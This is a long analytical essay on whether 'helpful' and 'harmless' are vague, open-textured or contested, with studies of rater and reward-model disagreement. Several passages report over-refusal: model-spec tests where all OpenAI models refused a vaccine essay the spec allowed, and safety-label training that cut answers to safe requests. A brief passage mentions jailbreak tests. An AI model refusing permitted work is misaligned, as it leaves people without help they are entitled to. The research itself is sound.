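Suppose a healthy adult asks a chatbot for a plan to go without food for a certain number of days. A one-day plan is harmless and a 60-day plan isn't, but there seems to be no particular day at which the plans stop being harmless, even if we know exactly how much risk each day adds. This lack of a sharp cut-off is called vagueness. A developer can remedy it with a rule, such as a three-day limit for anyone who hasn't seen a doctor. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the similar example of agreeing to call a man "tall" if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The three-day limit would make labels more consistent, but a four-day limit might have fitted the ordinary meaning of "harmless" equally well.

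Exact measurement also fails to help when a concept has several dimensions with no fixed weights. Suppose a user wants to get rid of a wasps' nest. One answer explains how to reach it from a ladder, and another recommends a poisoned bait that could kill a neighbour's cat. Here are invented scores for the two risks:

| Answer | Risk to the user | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 6 | 1 |
| Bait | 1 | 3 |

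If risk to others has weight w and risk to the user has weight 1 − w, the total harm is 6 − 5w for the ladder and 1 + 2w for the bait. The bait is more harmful if w is above about 0.71. The meaning of "harm" surely requires giving the neighbour's cat some weight, but it doesn't determine whether w is 0.6 or 0.8. If the bait were worse on both dimensions, it would be more harmful under any weights, so the missing weights matter only when the dimensions conflict. Claude's constitution likewise lists eight considerations without weights, although Askell and colleagues may expect good judgement to supply them in each case.

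Open texture concerns cases that nobody had in mind when the use of a word developed. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in "Verifiability" (1945). Shapiro and Roberts say a word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies. Waismann asked whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead would still be a cat.

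Suppose a man uploads his late mother's letters to a chatbot and asks for new ones in her voice, including one that forgives his brother. Would that letter harm her? People have long talked about harming the dead by slandering them or ignoring their wills, but they could assume that a dead woman wrote no more letters. Shapiro and Roberts point out that open texture can become evident when such an assumption fails. They quote a dictionary's example of the word "mother", which became unclear once three different women could produce the egg, carry the child and raise it.

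Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because we can't foresee every gap. When a new case appears, people can decide it one way, let the word take on two senses, or invent new terms such as "gestational mother". A developer can do the same with labelling instructions, but only after someone has noticed the case.

Waismann's account faces two objections. First, many philosophers think that scientific terms like "gold" refer to whatever underlying nature their samples turn out to share, so future science can answer questions that present usage can't. That approach seems less promising for "harm", unless harms share a hidden nature as samples of gold do. Second, Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann doesn't satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Someone unsure about the giant cat might simply not know what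 it is. Shapiro and Roberts's definition avoids this problem by requiring that nothing, known or unknown, settles the case.

The last form is essential contestability. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are the team that plays best. One team specialises in speed and another in accuracy, and each has supporters who sincerely think it plays best. All the supporters admire the same earlier team, but for different qualities.

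Something similar could happen when a student asks a chatbot to improve her essay. Some teachers would say the most helpful reply is a polished version she can study, and others would prefer comments that leave the rewriting to her. Both groups admire good tutors, but they disagree about what makes a tutor good. The table applies Gallie's seven conditions to "helpful" and "harmless".

| Gallie's condition | "Helpful" | "Harmless" |
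|---|---|---|
| It credits someone with a valued achievement | Yes | Weakly, since it mostly means the absence of something bad |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes | Yes, if we count the different kinds of harm |
| People can rank the parts in different orders | Yes | Yes |
| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes | Yes |
| Each side knows that others contest its use and understands their criteria | Often true of developers, less so of a rater working alone | The same |
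| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Perhaps a good tutor | Perhaps a careful doctor |
| Competition between the uses plausibly improves the achievement | Plausible | Doubtful |

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept, and Gallie adds the last two to distinguish it from a merely confused one. He admits that none of his own examples, which include art and democracy, fits all seven perfectly. "Helpful" fits the conditions fairly well, but "harmless" fits them less well, so its difficult cases are more likely to come from vagueness, conflicting dimensions or open texture.

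Gallie argues that these disputes can be rational even if they never end. An impressive game by the speed team may win over a wavering supporter of another team, while firmer supporters recognise its merits but do not switch teams.

### Four things that look similar

A request can seem to have no right answer when a fact about the asker is missing. If a user asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, the user could be a nurse or someone in crisis. Telling the rater which would remove most of the doubt, much as stating a motive changed most reward models' rankings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The chatbot may never find out, but the proportion of nurses among people who send this message is also a fact, and it could settle how to answer even if nobody has measured it.

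Some questions may have settled answers that nobody can know. On Timothy Williamson's account of vagueness, there is a sharp boundary between people who are tall and people who aren't, but we have no way to find it. For the fasting plans, this would mean that one exact length is the longest that is harmless. This sounds strange, but it preserves the principle that every plan is either harmless or not. Raters would presumably hesitate over the same plans whether or not the boundary existed.

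People can also share a concept but have opposed values. Suppose two raters read advice on climbing a cliff without a rope. Both call it harmful because it makes the climber more likely to die. One still prefers it to a refusal because she thinks adults should be free to live dangerously, and the other prefers the refusal. They disagree about which answer is better even though they agree about which is more harmful.

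Finally, two people may use one word in two senses. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree always stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people have made this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

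Chalmers proposes testing such disputes by forbidding the disputed word and checking whether the two people still disagree about a claim, stated in other words, that was part of their original dispute. If they do, the dispute wasn't only about the word. Otherwise it probably was, except in special cases where the language has no other words for the disagreement.

The test works well on Bai and colleagues' two standards for harmful inaccuracy, one covering any error and the other only confident errors. Suppose an answer hesitantly gives the wrong year for a battle. One worker calls it harmful under the broader standard, and another calls it harmless under the narrower one. Without the word "harmful", they agree that the year is wrong, the answer sounds unsure and nobody will get hurt, so their dispute is verbal. Two other workers might disagree about the same answer because one expects a student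 to repeat the mistake in an exam. Their dispute is partly about what will happen, so the result of the test depends on who is disagreeing as well as on the sentence.

### Arguing over how to use a word

Even when people agree on all the facts, the choice of a word can matter. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes two cooks who have tasted the same chilli but disagree about whether it is "spicy". If they agree to call it spicy, they will probably stop adding spice. Radio callers once had a similar argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an "athlete", although everyone knew how fast he was and what he had won.

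Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation, in which each speaker uses a word in a particular way partly to argue that others should use it that way too. For example, the United Nations defines torture as the infliction of severe physical or mental suffering to punish someone or obtain information. The US Justice Department formerly required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent loss of an important bodily function. Two officials who follow these different definitions may mean different things by "torture" when they argue about whether waterboarding is torture, but they still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

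The definition of "harmful" also has practical consequences in training. If it covers hesitant mistakes, reward models will learn to score them lower and chatbots will make fewer guesses. So the two crowdworkers can still have a real discussion about which standard Anthropic should adopt. Their existing concept of harm may not settle this, but the chatbot's purpose might. A medical chatbot might reasonably have a broader standard of harm than one that helps people write fantasy novels.

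Not every dispute about values works this way. *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (Marques) argues that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The climbing advice example supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since the raters already use "harmful" in the same way and still disagree about what the chatbot should do.

### What an answer has to do to cause harm

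In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) examines harm to decide what the criminal law may forbid. He connects it with setbacks to a person's interests and with wrongdoing. Elsewhere, he notes that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but that harm in the usual legal sense requires someone to invade an interest, either their own or another person's.

Whether harm requires a wrong matters for the tattoo guide. If an adult knowingly takes the risk and gets an infection, that sets back his interest in staying healthy. But a chatbot that gave him the instructions he asked for, along with an honest warning, may not have wronged him. In that case, the guide is harmful if a setback is enough for harm, but not if harm also requires a wrong. Two raters who differ only on this point are using "harmful" in different senses.

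Calling something a setback also requires a baseline. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) states the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event is harmful overall for someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Other philosophers compare the person's condition with how it was before the event, and *What it means for an event to harm* develops a version of this historical baseline.

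The two accounts give different results if the man will tattoo himself whatever the chatbot writes. Suppose the guide's method gives him a mild infection and his own would have given him a serious one. The numbers for his wellbeing are invented.

| Situation | Wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Before he asks | 100 |
| After he follows the guide | 90 |
| After a refusal, when he uses his own method | 70 |

On the counterfactual account, the guide benefits him, because 90 is better than 70, and the refusal harms him. With a historical baseline, the guide harms him, because its method takes him from 100 to 90. The refusal is harder to classify, because his wellbeing falls to 70 but his own method causes the infection. If the refusal isn't also a cause, a rater with a historical baseline should choose the guide as the more harmful answer and a rater with a counterfactual baseline should choose the refusal,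 even if both know every fact about the man.

Both accounts face objections. In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Ben Bradley considers the counterfactual account the most plausible one available but rejects it because of two problems, omission and pre-emption. He describes attempts to explain harm as "a mess", as quoted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

Both problems can arise with chatbots. Suppose a user asks about the weather, and the chatbot could also have told him about an unclaimed tax refund but didn't. He would have been better off if it had, so on the counterfactual account the omission harms him, which seems far too strong. Pre-emption occurs when something else would have produced the same result. Suppose a user injures himself by following a chatbot's instructions, but would otherwise have found the same instructions on a website a minute later. The chatbot's answer left him no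 worse off than he would have been without it, so the counterfactual account doesn't count it as harmful, although it led directly to the injury. Askell and colleagues treat the free availability of information as one of eight considerations, but on this account it can be decisive.

Hanna defends the account against both problems, but a later paper, also titled *Harm*, argues that the defence fails. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme tries to repair the account by giving priority to the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. This might help with the tax refund, but a refusal would still be a difficult case, because it looks harmful compared with the best answer the chatbot could have given and harmless compared with having no chatbot.

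Bradley concludes that moral theory should stop relying on the notion of harm. The lack of a good definition doesn't establish this on its own, since people can recognise chairs without being able to define them, and someone may still find a correct account. The tattoo case is stronger evidence that "harm" is underdetermined, because the accounts conflict even when all the facts are fixed. But ordinary usage might still favour one of them.

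### Two senses of "helpful"

Suppose the student who wants a better essay asks for a rewrite. She would learn more from comments, but she says she doesn't care about that and just wants something good to hand in. The rewrite is more helpful if "helpful" means doing what someone asks, but comments may be more helpful if it means benefiting the person who asked.

Two raters who agree about all this, and also agree that the chatbot should do as she asks, can disagree only about the word. But one of them might think her education matters more than her request, and then they have a real disagreement about what the chatbot should do.

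Feinberg's work on paternalism offers some support for following her request. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes him as writing that a rash person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". The student could say the same about her education. But Feinberg was arguing against criminal laws that protect people from themselves, and a chatbot that offers comments isn't forcing her to do anything. Her right to choose for herself doesn't obviously include a right to a rewritten essay.

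Askell and colleagues count both immediate wishes and long-term wellbeing toward helpfulness. This turns two senses of the word into two dimensions of one concept, so raters who follow the document no longer use "helpful" to mean different things. They still have to decide how to weigh the two dimensions, and whether "wellbeing" means what the student values now, what she would value after thinking about it, or what is good for her regardless of her opinion.

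### When the doubt is about the trade

Sometimes both words clearly apply and people still can't agree on the better answer. Suppose a novelist asks how a con artist would win a lonely pensioner's trust. Two raters agree that a detailed answer would help her and that a few other people who send the same request would use it to steal. Both raters give the answer 6 points for helpfulness and 2 for harm, and they give a refusal 0 for each. If one point of harm cancels λ points of helpfulness, the margin between the answer and the refusal is

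margin = 6 − 2λ

A rater with λ = 2 prefers the answer by 2 points, and one with λ = 4 prefers the refusal by 2, even though they agree completely about how helpful and how harmful the answer is. The meanings of "helpful" and "harmful" don't determine how much help makes up for a given amount of harm, so if any word is underdetermined here, it is "better".

Developers have to choose such a rate even if they never write it down. Bai and colleagues influenced it when they chose the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Claude's constitution avoids the trade-off for its seven absolute prohibitions, but most requests fall outside those. A reward model that gives only one score combines an estimate of help, an estimate of harm, and the rate between them. If two such models disagree about the novelist's request, their scores don't show which of the three is responsible. Separate scores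 for helpfulness and harm, like those from the two Beaver models, make it easier to tell.

### The realist reply

Moral realists think that at least some moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone believes. A realist can accept that people will always disagree about the tattoo guide and conclude only that some of them are wrong, perhaps because they reasoned badly, absorbed a prejudice or had a stake in one answer.

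Disagreement doesn't mean a question has no answer. Chalmers gives the example of whether the number of odd digits in the first 10^100 digits of pi is odd or even. Nobody could do the count, but there is still an answer. A critic can point out that we know what counting digits would involve, whereas Gallie saw no general principle for deciding which use of a contested concept is best. The realist can reply that lacking an agreed method is just another kind of ignorance.

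This reply shows that disagreement doesn't prove underdetermination, but it doesn't show that a correct answer exists in any particular case. The realist still has to explain what would make one baseline for harm correct rather than another if all the facts about people's lives and language are compatible with both.

Chalmers's test gives realists some help with a different question. A follower of Kant and someone who judges acts only by their consequences may disagree about whether an act is right. If we forbid the word "right", they will talk about what people "ought" to do. If we forbid all moral words, they can't state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they may have reached bedrock, a concept so basic that no other words can express the dispute, so he doesn't conclude that the dispute was only verbal.

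"Ought" is a better candidate for bedrock than "harmful". Once we have described the tattoo case in terms of infections, consent and what would have happened otherwise, the main question left is whether the chatbot ought to give the man the guide. Realism is therefore more plausible about what the chatbot should do than about whether the guide is "harmful". Even so, a real dispute needn't have a correct answer. People can also genuinely disagree while using a word differently, as the argument over the chilli illustrates, though philosophers have often assumed that people who disagree in moral terms mean the same thing by them.

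Realists, who believe in objective moral truths, can also accept that some cases are underdetermined. They may doubt, for example, that there is an exact day on which a fasting plan stops being harmless. It could also be correct for the chatbot to give the man the guide, because he will otherwise hurt himself more seriously, even if nothing settles whether the guide "harms" him. A developer convinced of this could tell raters to prefer the guide in such cases without first choosing between the two accounts of harm.

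## Whether people split in the same places, and whether clearer definitions reduce the split

If "harmless" doesn't settle whether the tattoo guide is acceptable, people who understand the word and know all the facts would probably disagree about the guide too. A more exact instruction should then reduce their disagreement, because it specifies what the word leaves open. Researchers can check both predictions, but a positive result on either could have other explanations, since raters also split over matters of taste and a clear instruction also corrects misunderstandings.

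### What raters disagree about

Most preference datasets record one label per pair, which hides any split. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two datasets that kept every rater's label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. About 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed.

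The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Gift advice in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of hot pots, with a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
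| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
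| Two different refusals | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A flawed answer to a mathematics question | 14% | 24% |

The researchers judged that more than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than careless labelling. The percentages are approximate because three of the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes when each labelled another 50 pairs per dataset (kappa 0.59 and 0.58).

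Few of these disputes seem to be about what "helpful" means. Someone who wants 53 words about necklaces and someone who wants 356 may both understand the word well. If the more helpful answer depends on the asker's taste, the rater is missing a fact about the asker.

In MultiPref, raters split over two different refusals four times as often as over whether to refuse at all. Both answers to the question about Latinos rejected its premise, one with general remarks about privilege and the other with an apology and a correction. People who agree that a chatbot shouldn't go along with a request can evidently still disagree about how it should decline.

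These figures are shares of the disputed pairs, so they can't show whether raters disagree more often about refusals. If about 16% of *all* MultiPref pairs also involve a refusal for safety, raters dispute those pairs no more often than the rest. HelpSteer2's figure is probably 0% because it contains few dangerous requests.

### One score for a divided group

In theory, a reward model should have a small margin when raters split evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from Llama 3 8B, some on the majority's choice for each pair and some on every rater's label. They also tested two public reward models, which are now fairly old.

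One of their models learned to predict the 1-to-5 ratings that HelpSteer2's raters gave each answer. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner, by 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and by 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. The gap for divided votes was closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

The researchers also tested whether small margins could identify the disputed pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 0.494 on MultiPref and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 0.400. The researchers' own ordinary reward models scored between 0.438 and 0.489 across the two datasets. A single reward model's margin is therefore almost useless for identifying disputed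 pairs.

AI judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. One judge did so in 73.1% of MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and 76.0% of pairs where they were strongly divided. When raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Developers who used such a judge to label borderline requests would get fairly consistent labels that don't show that people disagree.

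*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a Chinese developer's account of building a large preference dataset, reports that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial features such as text format. If different reward models learn different superficial features, a split among people could lead to sign disagreement that has little to do with what those people disagreed about. Nobody seems to have tested this.

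### Predicting a spread of scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what happens when developers pool labels from people who disagree. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the task the rater was doing. It proves that, with unlimited data, ordinary training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer would be preferred to another answer in the pool.

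The rule can have odd results. Suppose two groups of raters rank four answers to the request for a homemade tattoo gun:

| Share of raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 60% | Guide, safety advice, explained refusal, blunt refusal |
| 40% | Safety advice, explained refusal, blunt refusal, guide |

The guide beats each of the other three answers 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The safety advice beats the guide only 40% of the time but always beats the two refusals, so its average is 80%. A reward model trained on all four answers would score the safety advice higher than the guide, although most raters prefer the guide. If it were trained on only the guide and the safety advice, it would score the guide higher.

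Two reward models could therefore rank this pair in opposite orders even with the same raters, the same instructions and no training noise. The disagreement would come entirely from the other answers in each dataset.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a spread of scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

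P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given point. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, about 92% of raters should prefer answer 1. If both standard deviations are 2, only about 64% should. Another version predicts how likely each of several fixed scores is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When they pooled the two kinds of comparison, they didn't label which was which for the model. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains, and attributed the rest to hidden context.

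| Training labels | r² with a mean and standard deviation | r² with fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The drop in the last row shows that the method can detect two sets of instructions in one dataset without being told about them. The harmlessness labels also have a lower r² than the helpfulness labels, as we would expect if raters apply "harmful" less uniformly. But Siththaranjan and colleagues count random slips as hidden context too, so harder comparisons or less careful raters could also lower r². The values depend heavily on the version of the method, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

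The spread can help with safety. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety training. With fixed scores, the model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time. When they judged each answer by the low end of its predicted spread instead of its average, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons did not drop.

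The method is less good at finding individual disputes. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2 (0.5 is chance). Their own versions, which learn from how many raters gave each label, reached 0.615 on MultiPref and up to 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is still far from reliable.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't distinguish raters who are all unsure from two groups who are each certain. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by generating many possible scores for each answer, which can cluster around several values. When compared with repeated human ratings, the predicted scores had several peaks more often when raters disagreed more. Two peaks for the tattoo guide would suggest that raters fall into two camps, but wouldn't show what they disagree about.

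Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a model trained on HelpSteer2 to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test built from real conversations with chatbots, by how likely their answers were to get both the lowest and the highest rating. They read the top 50 and found that in 21 of them (42%), the disagreement was about complying or refusing, compared with 4% of the disputed pairs in HelpSteer2 itself. Refusals may therefore cause only a small share of all human disagreements but a large share of the most extreme ones. The researchers didn't collect new ratings to check the model's predictions.

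### Opposed sides can approve of the same answer

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that people were much less divided over AI answers on political issues than the issues would suggest. In the study, 7,434 Americans each gave their position on four of 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control, and rated one AI answer on each. Approval ran from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. The table shows average approval for answers written by GPT 5.4.

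| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Every issue had at least one answer with an approval above 0.60 from both sides. Only 4% of balanced answers got a very low rating, compared with 14% of one-sided answers. When raters judged fairness, balanced answers scored on average at most 2% lower than answers that took the rater's own side.

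The exceptions matter for the underdetermination reading. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the answer on their own side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute these large drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers were "not two sides of this coin". These people disagree about what a good answer is, which is closer to Gallie's idea of a contested concept than a disagreement about whether an answer is balanced.

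The study doesn't show how people would choose between two answers, because each participant rated only one answer per issue. People gave their highest ratings to answers on their own side, so if asked to choose between the two one-sided answers, they would presumably have split along political lines. A high rate of sign disagreement on such a pair would therefore be compatible with broad agreement that a third answer is acceptable.

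### Comparing reward models with people

To test whether people and reward models split in the same places, researchers would take a few thousand response pairs, record for each one how evenly people split and how often reward models make opposite choices, and see whether the same pairs rank highest on both measures. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

The closest results compare reward models with people's average ratings. *Artificial Hivemind* measured the correlation between models' scores and human ratings on 500 items. For INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, it was 0.246 on all 500 but 0.108 on the 325 that raters disagreed about most. Even a perfect reward model would show some of this drop, because average ratings are less stable when raters disagree. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* compared reward models with a public ranking of things, people and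 concepts, and found a closer match among the 100 highest-rated items (tau 0.19) than among the 100 lowest-rated (0.08). A single ranking doesn't show where voters disagreed, though.

Luo and colleagues could publish the separate votes of their three researchers, which would show how often people split on pairs that strongly divide reward models.

If people agree on the pairs that divide reward models, the problem is in the reward models or their training, and the concept is probably fine. If people split on the same pairs, the result is harder to interpret, because training noise also makes reward models disagree more often on close pairs. Researchers would have to compare pairs with similar margins and check whether human disagreement still predicts which pairs the reward models rank in opposite orders. Even then, the raters might be split over values or taste. If people split where reward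 models agree, the reward models have most likely just learned the majority's choice.

### Twelve chatbots and a written specification

The second check is whether clearer text reduces disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where a long written specification fails to do this. They tested chat models and AI judges, not trained reward models.

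The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and, for each, had language models write a request that brings the two into conflict. They added two versions of each request in which the user leans toward one of the values. After they removed failed attempts, more than 410,000 requests remained. One is for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

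Twelve chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed each model's answer on it. The disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve models. Suppose a request asks whether an internet company should charge poorer regions less. If six models score 5 on social equity and six score 2, the disagreement score is 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. Of about 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

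Next, the researchers checked answers from five OpenAI models against the version of the company's Model Spec published at the time. Three AI judges read the full Spec with each answer, and the researchers flagged an answer if most judges rated it as violating the Spec or as unclear in its compliance.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of the five answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
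| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The first column would rise with disagreement anyway, since five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The second column is more informative, because five very different answers should usually include an acceptable one unless the text makes that difficult. In the group with the most disagreement, all five were flagged 9.7% of the time, about 13 times the rate in the group with the least.

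In some of these cases, the Spec's principles conflict. Helping with a risky but possibly legitimate research question may break the safety rules, while refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions. Such conflicts can't explain most of the disagreement, however, because even in the most disputed group, at least one answer passed about 90% of the time.

More often, the rules may let too many answers pass. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all the answers. A rule that only separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones gives a reward model no basis for ranking two acceptable ones.

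Agreement among models didn't guarantee compliance with the Spec either. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although the Spec required them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The researchers think the refusals violated the Spec, but a defender could cite its requirement for factual accuracy.

The three judges often disagreed despite having the same text. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers, compared with a little over half expected by chance from their flagging rates. The overall kappa was 0.42.

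In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it wrote one. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories makes the curriculum less accurate. Both models were given the same requirement of factual accuracy, which was supposed to make the standard clearer, but they differed over whether an omission can violate it.

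This still doesn't show that written text fails to reduce disagreement, because the researchers didn't have the same judges rate the same answers with a vaguer text or with none. A kappa of 0.42 might be a large improvement over either. In a summary with the same title, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) add that pretraining data and other parts of training, as well as gaps in the Spec, could explain the differences between chat models. They also relied mainly on Claude models to measure the disagreement.

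### Reward models that take an explicit rule

An ordinary reward model has only the labels from which to work out a rule. Several newer designs receive the rule directly.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argue in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that raters with vague instructions fall back on personal biases. In one of their experiments, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would be useless to people elsewhere.

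Their method starts with a policy that assigns each kind of request to one of three responses: comply, refuse briefly, or refuse with sympathy. It then breaks a good response into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", and a language model estimates the probability that each is true. The total score is

total = ordinary reward score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is one of these probabilities, or a probability calculated from several of them, and w is its weight. The researchers fit the weights on artificial answers so that the total ranks a perfect refusal above a judgemental one, and a judgemental one above dangerous instructions.

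Human evaluators compared three chatbots:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more unsafe answers. This result mostly compares two ways of applying one policy, rather than exact instructions with vague ones, because the people who wrote the human safety labels also had detailed guidelines and months of experience with similar ones. Applying even simple statements took a capable model. On 518 hand-labelled answers, accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 93.6% for the largest.

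Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on the policy, so their method starts after the hardest decision. A good grader will consistently favour the guide to homemade tattoo guns if the policy lists them under "comply", and the refusal if it lists them under "refuse".

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a more flexible system that scores and ranks a set of answers by any principle written in ordinary language. They wrote 200 principles, using 150 for training and the other 50 for testing. The model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the language model it was built from and 63.0% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an ordinary reward model. In a separate test, principles with clear priorities and structured rules worked best.

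That test can't show how much a clear principle reduces disagreement, because the researchers removed most of the disputed cases before it began. Four AI judges ranked the answers, and the researchers kept only the parts of the rankings that enough judges supported. Two people then checked each ranking, and the researchers dropped any that either person rejected. The principles also concern qualities such as tone, structure and clarity, which rarely raise the same problems as harm.

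*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some further support for writing criteria down. Its developers found many pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained raters couldn't confidently pick the better response. AI labelling improved when they first wrote out the preference criteria for each pair.

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) apply the idea closer to the refusal boundary. Their reward model takes as input a safety policy divided into categories, each describing what is allowed. They trained it on real conversations, varying the policy by adding and removing categories and making the descriptions stricter or more lenient. Users can then change the standard without retraining the model.

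One experiment used answers that each violated a single category of the policy. The model judged 84.3% of them unsafe under the full policy. When the researchers deleted the relevant category, that share fell by only 12.5 points, to about 72%. When they instead replaced the category with a rule that explicitly allowed the content, the share fell by 70.8 points, to about 14%. Judgments in the other categories barely changed.

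An explicit rule therefore had a very strong effect, but deleting one had a weak effect. When a category was deleted, the model mostly still treated the content it had covered as unsafe, even though the training labels count content that no category prohibits as safe. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a leftover bias toward common safety norms. If other reward models have different leftover biases, they could agree wherever a policy has a rule and disagree wherever it has none. Testing several reward models with the same policy, and then with one category removed, would show whether this happens.

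### When a rule removes the disagreement

None of these studies measures how often separately trained reward models disagree before and after they receive a clearer rule. Even if disagreement fell, we would still need to know why.

Suppose several reward models that accept written rules score the tattoo guide against a refusal, for the man who will otherwise tattoo himself more dangerously. Given only the word "harmless", they disagree. They all score the guide higher under one developer's rule, which measures harm against what would have happened otherwise, but they all score the refusal higher under another developer's rule, which compares the effects of following an answer with the man's condition before he asked.

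Both rules remove the disagreement, so the resulting agreement can't show that either one captures what "harmless" originally meant. A rule that counts every answer over 100 words as harmful would also produce nearly perfect agreement, but it would do so by replacing the original instruction with a different one.

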